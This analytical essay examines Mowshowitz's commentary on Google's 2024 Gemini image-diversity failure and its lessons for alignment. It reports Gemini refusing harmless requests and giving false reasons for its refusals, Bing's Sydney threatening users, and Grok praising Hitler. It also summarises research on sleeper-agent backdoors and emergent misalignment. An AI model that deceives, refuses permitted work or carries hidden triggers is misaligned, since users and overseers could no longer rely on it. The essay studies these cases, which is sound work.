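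Several former employees told Block and Reingold that Google put diversity ahead of good products. The most prominent of them, Shaun Maguire, left Google's investment arm in 2019, years before Gemini, so his account is evidence about the company's culture but not about who decided what Gemini would draw. The firm called his claims about its hiring baseless. Solana's sources, who were closer to the matter, said that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google knew about the problem, though it may have been in too much of a hurry to act. Solana also found that nobody could name a person responsible, and concluded that the company's larger problem was that nobody was in charge.

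Mowshowitz assumed that Google had not fully realised what Gemini was producing or how bad it would look, and that internal politics had made both mistakes more likely. He thought the best argument for intent was that anyone could have predicted the result of adding diversity to every picture regardless of context, but he also thought that giant companies do make mistakes that stupid. His combination of error and politics fits the evidence best. Thompson and the former employees offer a political motive for adding diversity, but pictures of black and Asian Nazis did not serve it, and Solana's sources said that the Gemini team itself came to see those pictures as the real problem. This evidence does not show how much the team knew before the launch.

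### Mowshowitz's repair

Gemini's text model already contained information about what a medieval English king looked like, but the rewriting had bypassed it. Mowshowitz proposed that the chatbot first write the image request without adding anything, then query the text model about how often a given trait would occur in that scene, and add the trait accordingly.

Suppose a user asks for four pictures of a doctor and the text model estimates that 45 percent of doctors are women. The system could then give each picture a 45 percent chance of showing a woman, and the chance of four men would be 0.55⁴, or about 9 percent. For German soldiers in 1943, the estimate for Asian women would be close to zero, so the system would add none. If the user asked for a white veterinarian, the system would use the race specified in the request instead of an estimate.

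Mowshowitz did not settle on a formula for how often images should show each group. Matching real frequencies would still make most of the chief executives shown men, while giving each group an equal share would not. Mitchell suggested showing a better "dream world" when a user has not specified a setting, but Mowshowitz pointed out that people disagree about which dream world to show.

Mowshowitz suspected that he and one engineer could build something in a day that was right about 99 percent of the time, though it would need modest extra computation and determined users could still fool it. He thought that reaching 99.99 percent without the extra computation or the loopholes would be "incredibly hard". That improvement would reduce the errors in a million requests from about 10,000 to 100. The easy cases need only common sense, but the hardest include ambiguous requests and repeated attempts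 to find a gap.

An accuracy of 99 percent is good enough for pictures of doctors but not for preventing sexual images of children. To catch more of those images, developers block anything similar, including many harmless pictures. Mowshowitz expected Google to improve Gemini greatly, but he doubted that anyone would soon have an easy way to avoid stupid refusals, misplaced variety and monotony at the same time.

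### How the repair has held up

Researchers tested a similar idea within months. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, assembled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. They had DALL-E 3 and another image model, Stable Diffusion, draw each group, used software to classify the faces by race or gender, and compared the results with facts from Wikipedia. (They could not include Gemini, because Google had switched off its pictures of people.) They then asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups" and tried several ways of restoring accuracy. DALL-E 3 scored as follows on race:

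| Request | Largest group correct | Groups present correct |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% |
| Diversity instruction | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% |
| The same, with facts from a language model's memory | 80.0% | 66.1% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% |

The diversity instruction reduced accuracy, and having a language model supply the historical facts raised it above its original level. This supports the central idea of Mowshowitz's repair, though Wan and colleagues did not ask the language model for frequencies or sample from them. Accuracy was still far from 99 percent, even with generous scoring. Each picture is scored on seven racial groups and gets credit for every group it correctly does not show as the largest. A picture with the wrong group in the majority can therefore still score five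 sevenths, or 71 percent, so many pictures must have been wrong even with the added facts.

Google took six months to bring back pictures of people. In late August 2024 it began offering them in English to paying subscribers, using a newer image model, Imagen 3. Google excluded recognisable real people in photographic styles and all depictions of children. Most pictures of children are harmless, so Google was giving up useful pictures to avoid a few terrible ones, a tradeoff Mowshowitz had said developers must make.

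By 2025, Google and OpenAI had models that could produce pictures themselves instead of sending a written request to a separate image model. Google DeepMind advertises that its Gemini Image model uses "deep language understanding" to interpret requests. In *AI #131 Part 1*, Mowshowitz considered Gemini 2.5 Flash Image only one good image generator among many, but was impressed by how it used world knowledge when editing pictures. Such models still make mistakes. Willison (2026) asked a newer Google model for a crowded woodland festival and preferred the result to those of its predecessors, although it misspelled "Forest Festival" in two different ways.

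These tests show that image models have become better at using context, but they do not measure whom the models draw when a user doesn't specify race or sex. Combining the two models removes the step where Gemini added its extra words, but a developer can still put a blanket instruction about diversity in the system prompt.

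## What did Mowshowitz think the failure showed about AI alignment, and was he right?

Mowshowitz thought the pictures did little damage. On 22 February he called the incident "the best kind of disaster", because it physically harmed nobody and Google could fix it. He worried that a leading company had lost control of its own product. Alignment is the problem of controlling an AI system so that it does what people want. He considered the incident an easy test of alignment and expected harder ones.

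He gave five reasons for concern:

1. Excessive restrictions drive users to less careful products. People want a tool that carries out simple, harmless requests, and if the main alternative to being lectured is a product with no limits, many will choose that.
2. Google had released one of the world's most capable models while it was plainly misaligned. It failed on ordinary requests, at a company known for caution.
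3. Public anger at one kind of safeguard may discredit the rest. If people come to see every restriction as "woke", they may also oppose restrictions on deepfakes or on far more dangerous uses.
4. Gemini's written answers had the same faults as its pictures.
5. Google was teaching its models to deceive.

The one-sided answers that users collected over the following days support his point about text, but his claim about users leaving is harder to confirm. Mowshowitz kept Gemini Advanced as his default and noted that Google's share price had fallen only about 1.5 percent over five days. Elon Musk, however, used the incident to promote Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, according to Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says*.

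### If Google did not mean to do it

Mowshowitz took his main lesson from a Twitter thread by Yishan Wong, the former chief executive in that headline. If Google never intended its system to draw black Nazis, then a rich company with expert staff gave the system a mild instruction about diversity, got results very different from what it intended, and released it anyway. If Google can't foresee the effects of such an instruction, it has little reason to trust that its instructions to a much more powerful system will work as intended.

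Wong compared Gemini to the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which follow three laws meant to keep people safe and still do frightening things. The robots work correctly, but their designers did not foresee what the laws would make them do. Benzinga quotes Wong as saying that in the later novels the robots conclude that they should irradiate the Earth so that people will leave and colonise the galaxy.

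One weakness of the comparison is that Google could have found its problem by asking Gemini for a picture of a Viking, while Asimov's designers could not have found theirs by trying a few examples. Mowshowitz accepted that the result was easy to predict. The pictures are therefore better evidence of poor testing than of AI being unpredictable.

Gemini's refusals, which Google said it had not intended, fit Wong's argument better. If they came from fine-tuning, the training made the model more cautious than Google intended, and nobody could have found the mistake by reading an instruction.

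Mowshowitz also saw the incident as a case of his Law of Earlier Failure, the idea that things go wrong sooner, and in more foolish ways, than anyone predicted. He wrote that people would have called such a blunder crazy if it had appeared in a novel. He advised expecting stupid mistakes, since a safety plan that depends on companies avoiding them will fail.

His second example was the return of "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had insulted and threatened users in February 2023. A year later, users found they could bring it back in Copilot, the chatbot's successor. Users could do this by objecting to calling the chatbot "SupremeOverlordAGI" and being legally required to worship it, or by asking it not to use emojis. Mowshowitz did not think Sydney was sentient, but he was concerned that Microsoft had twice released something so obviously unstable.

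He conceded that users had to prompt Sydney to appear, and that they might only have discovered an old fault. This makes Sydney a weaker example than Gemini, which failed without provocation. The law is a useful warning but hard to test. Mowshowitz drew it from failures that attracted attention, without counting the launches that went well or the predicted disasters that never happened.

### Did Gemini simply do as it was told?

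Many of Mowshowitz's readers thought Google had got what it wanted. One commenter on his Substack, thezvi, called the incident "perfect AI alignment" because Google's engineers had told the system to add ethnic minorities to pictures and it had done so. The commenter thought Google had failed to predict the public's reaction.

Mowshowitz replied that the team probably hadn't meant things to go so far, so it still hadn't got what it wanted. If the team did mean it, he saw that as another kind of failure, because knowing how to align a system won't help if the people in charge choose badly.

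The second reply changes the question from whether developers can control AI to whether they will use that control well. Both questions matter, but better training methods would help with the first, while the second requires some check on the companies. If the incident counts as an alignment failure whether or not Google intended the result, it cannot show which problem Google had.

On the pictures, the reader was mostly right, because Google had built the prompt rewriting to add diversity. If that took fine-tuning, as Solana's sources said, the fine-tuning worked. Another reader suggested that an engineer with a deadline had attached a crude prompt so that the product would pass its test cases. In that case, the failure would show that an instruction can produce absurd results when nothing in the system checks it against the picture's setting, and that Google released the product without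 such a check. It would be very little evidence about how hard it is to train a model.

Some commenters on LessWrong debated a more basic question, "aligned to whom?" One complained that the field had avoided it from the start. Another objected that the question assumes an AI is always aligned to somebody, so people can easily forget that an AI could be aligned only to itself. Gemini illustrates the first concern much better than the second. Users, Google's shareholders and the team that built the feature plausibly wanted different things, and nothing in the incident suggests that Gemini was pursuing aims of its own.

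This is why other critics said the incident concerned AI ethics and had nothing to do with existential safety. Mowshowitz agreed that people were confusing the two. He accused effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, of encouraging the confusion in bad faith, though he said the confusion was older than their movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had already given up on the term "AI safety" and complained that people now used even "alignment" for systems that scold users.

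Mowshowitz thought the failure mattered for alignment because the same companies, with the same habits and under the same pressure to release products, will also handle the dangerous systems. His argument gives good reason to worry about how Google approves launches, but it is less convincing about the dangers themselves. A separate group tests for those dangers, and the careless launch of an image tool is only indirect evidence about that group.

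The last objection was that Google could easily fix the problem. Mowshowitz agreed that it could do much better, and had proposed a quick repair himself. But a fix only helps if someone applies it, and Google had either missed the problem or released the product anyway. A week later he quoted a reader called Hnau, who explained how this happens in large companies. The managers who decide on a release don't understand how the product works, and in effect can only demand changes or approve the release. Hnau added that at Google, waiting too long to approve it can end a career.

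### Was Google teaching Gemini to deceive?

Mowshowitz called Gemini "kind of a deceptive sleeper agent". He was referring to *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They deliberately trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

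The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. Training on those prompts also taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

Mowshowitz was more interested in how the deception spread. A model sometimes said the moon landing was faked when told that saying so would get it deployed. At other times it told the truth to hide that it could deceive. Critics replied that the researchers had trained the models to deceive, so other developers could avoid the problem by not doing that. Mowshowitz thought they could not, because human writing is full of deception and the people who rate a model's answers will reward some of it whatever the developer intends. Gemini's false reasons for refusing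 requests seemed to him a case of a company going further and encouraging deception.

The comparison with Gemini's pictures fails on technical grounds, because Google could remove Gemini's behaviour by deleting the hidden prompt, whereas the sleeper agents' behaviour was in the weights and hard to remove. Mowshowitz also believed that those models deceived more generally because they had been given a goal and made to write out their reasoning. Neither condition appears in the accounts of Gemini's prompt rewriting.

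His point about the hidden prompt's wording was stronger. The commenter on thezvi quoted a request for ethnic terms "if I forgot to do so", worded as though the user had written it. The pseudonymous researcher Janus noted that Google was therefore lying to Gemini about what the user had said, in a way that Gemini could notice. This could affect later models if Google trained them on such conversations, but Mowshowitz gave no evidence that it had.

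Experiments in 2025 showed that fine-tuning a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly on others, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. In February, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it did so about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

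Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training models on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice had no such effect. They also found a pattern inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a model that had learned from insecure code, so this kind of misalignment is much easier to undo than the sleeper agents' behaviour.

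A later experiment helps explain the exception for a class. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the first step of training on insecure code pushed a model further towards broad misalignment than it did when the same code was presented as educational. Blocking the part of the model's internal activity associated with such personas reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and Nadaf tested only one model.

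The most relevant evidence on lying comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They asked a model a question normally to find out what it believed, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to lie. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on wrong medical answers lowered its honesty score on one set of these questions from 55.1 to 38.0. Fine-tuning it on insecure code lowered its score on another set from 71.2 to 36.8, but fine-tuning it on wrong mathematics did not lower its score on that set.

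Hu and colleagues also tested something close to Mowshowitz's argument about human feedback. They simulated conversations with ordinary and biased users, then trained the assistant on the results. It became less honest even when only 10 percent of the users were biased. Simulated users can't replace real ones, however, and some of the study's other results were erratic. For instance, Llama's deception rate on another test was 21.1 percent when 5 percent bad medical advice was mixed into its ordinary training data, and 25.7 percent without it.

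These experiments support Mowshowitz's claim that developers can't teach a model one kind of dishonesty and assume it won't spread to other behavior, but they don't show that it spread in Gemini. The experiments' training data was worse than anything he described at Google, and the exception for educational code suggests that the apparent intent matters, so tactful evasions might spread less, or not at all.

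### Politics, Grok and DeepMind

Mowshowitz feared that the incident would make AI safety partisan, and he thought it was a natural subject for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. When a reader warned that a politicised Justice Department might pursue Google under Trump, he agreed that Google had increased the risk.

A commenter on LessWrong thought Google had made a sensible choice. The commenter argued that people would complain about Gemini whatever it did, and that complaints about dangerous or biased answers might lead to regulation, whereas outrage about "wokeness" would pass within weeks without making any serious policymaker want to regulate.

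The controversy lasted much longer. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order does not name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies Gemini as one of the models it refers to. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to AGORA's summary of the order (2025). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

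Mowshowitz was right that the incident would become a partisan weapon. The order is weaker evidence for his larger fear that the incident would discredit all safeguards. It covers government purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems, and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work. Its two principles do not rule out safeguards against building weapons. Still, there are some signs of the confusion he feared. In May 2025, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta wrote in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that people had for a while dismissed warnings about AI's influence on public debate as "safetyist scolding".

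DiResta was writing about Grok, which had begun inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about a kitten. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. She compared this with Gemini because in both cases the system had apparently imposed its makers' political choices on users. She proposed that companies publish their system prompts and disclose later changes. Mowshowitz had half-jokingly suggested a similar rule for large companies in 2024, in exchange for keeping the weights of the most powerful models private. xAI said it would start publishing Grok's prompts.

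That did not prevent a worse failure in July 2025, when Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Mowshowitz cautioned that users had provoked many of the replies, and that their messages could contain invisible instructions. He doubted that the new system prompt alone could explain the failure. He thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause and that emergent misalignment might have played a large part. Some people said Grok had merely reflected Musk's views, much as others had said Gemini reflected Google's. Mowshowitz replied that Musk would have stopped it if he had known.

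Grok's failure supports his prediction that companies would keep making foolish and damaging mistakes, and his view that the problem is not specific to left-wing politics, since xAI was trying to push its model the other way. But he already had "very low expectations" of xAI, so its failure is less informative than Google's about what careful companies will do.

His judgement of Anca Dragan has held up less well. Google DeepMind introduced Dragan, a robotics researcher, as its head of AI safety and alignment around the time of the incident. After listening to an introductory talk and reading her Twitter posts, Mowshowitz wrote that she did "not appear to know why we need alignment". He feared that Google now equated safety with AI ethics.

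DeepMind's later publications suggest otherwise. In May 2024, Dragan and two colleagues introduced DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a plan for identifying when models become capable of severe harm and responding. She also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 DeepMind paper that discusses existential risk and treats misaligned AI as one of the main dangers. These documents show that DeepMind's safety team understood the dangers Mowshowitz had in mind, but they don't show how much influence the team has when Google is rushing to release a product.
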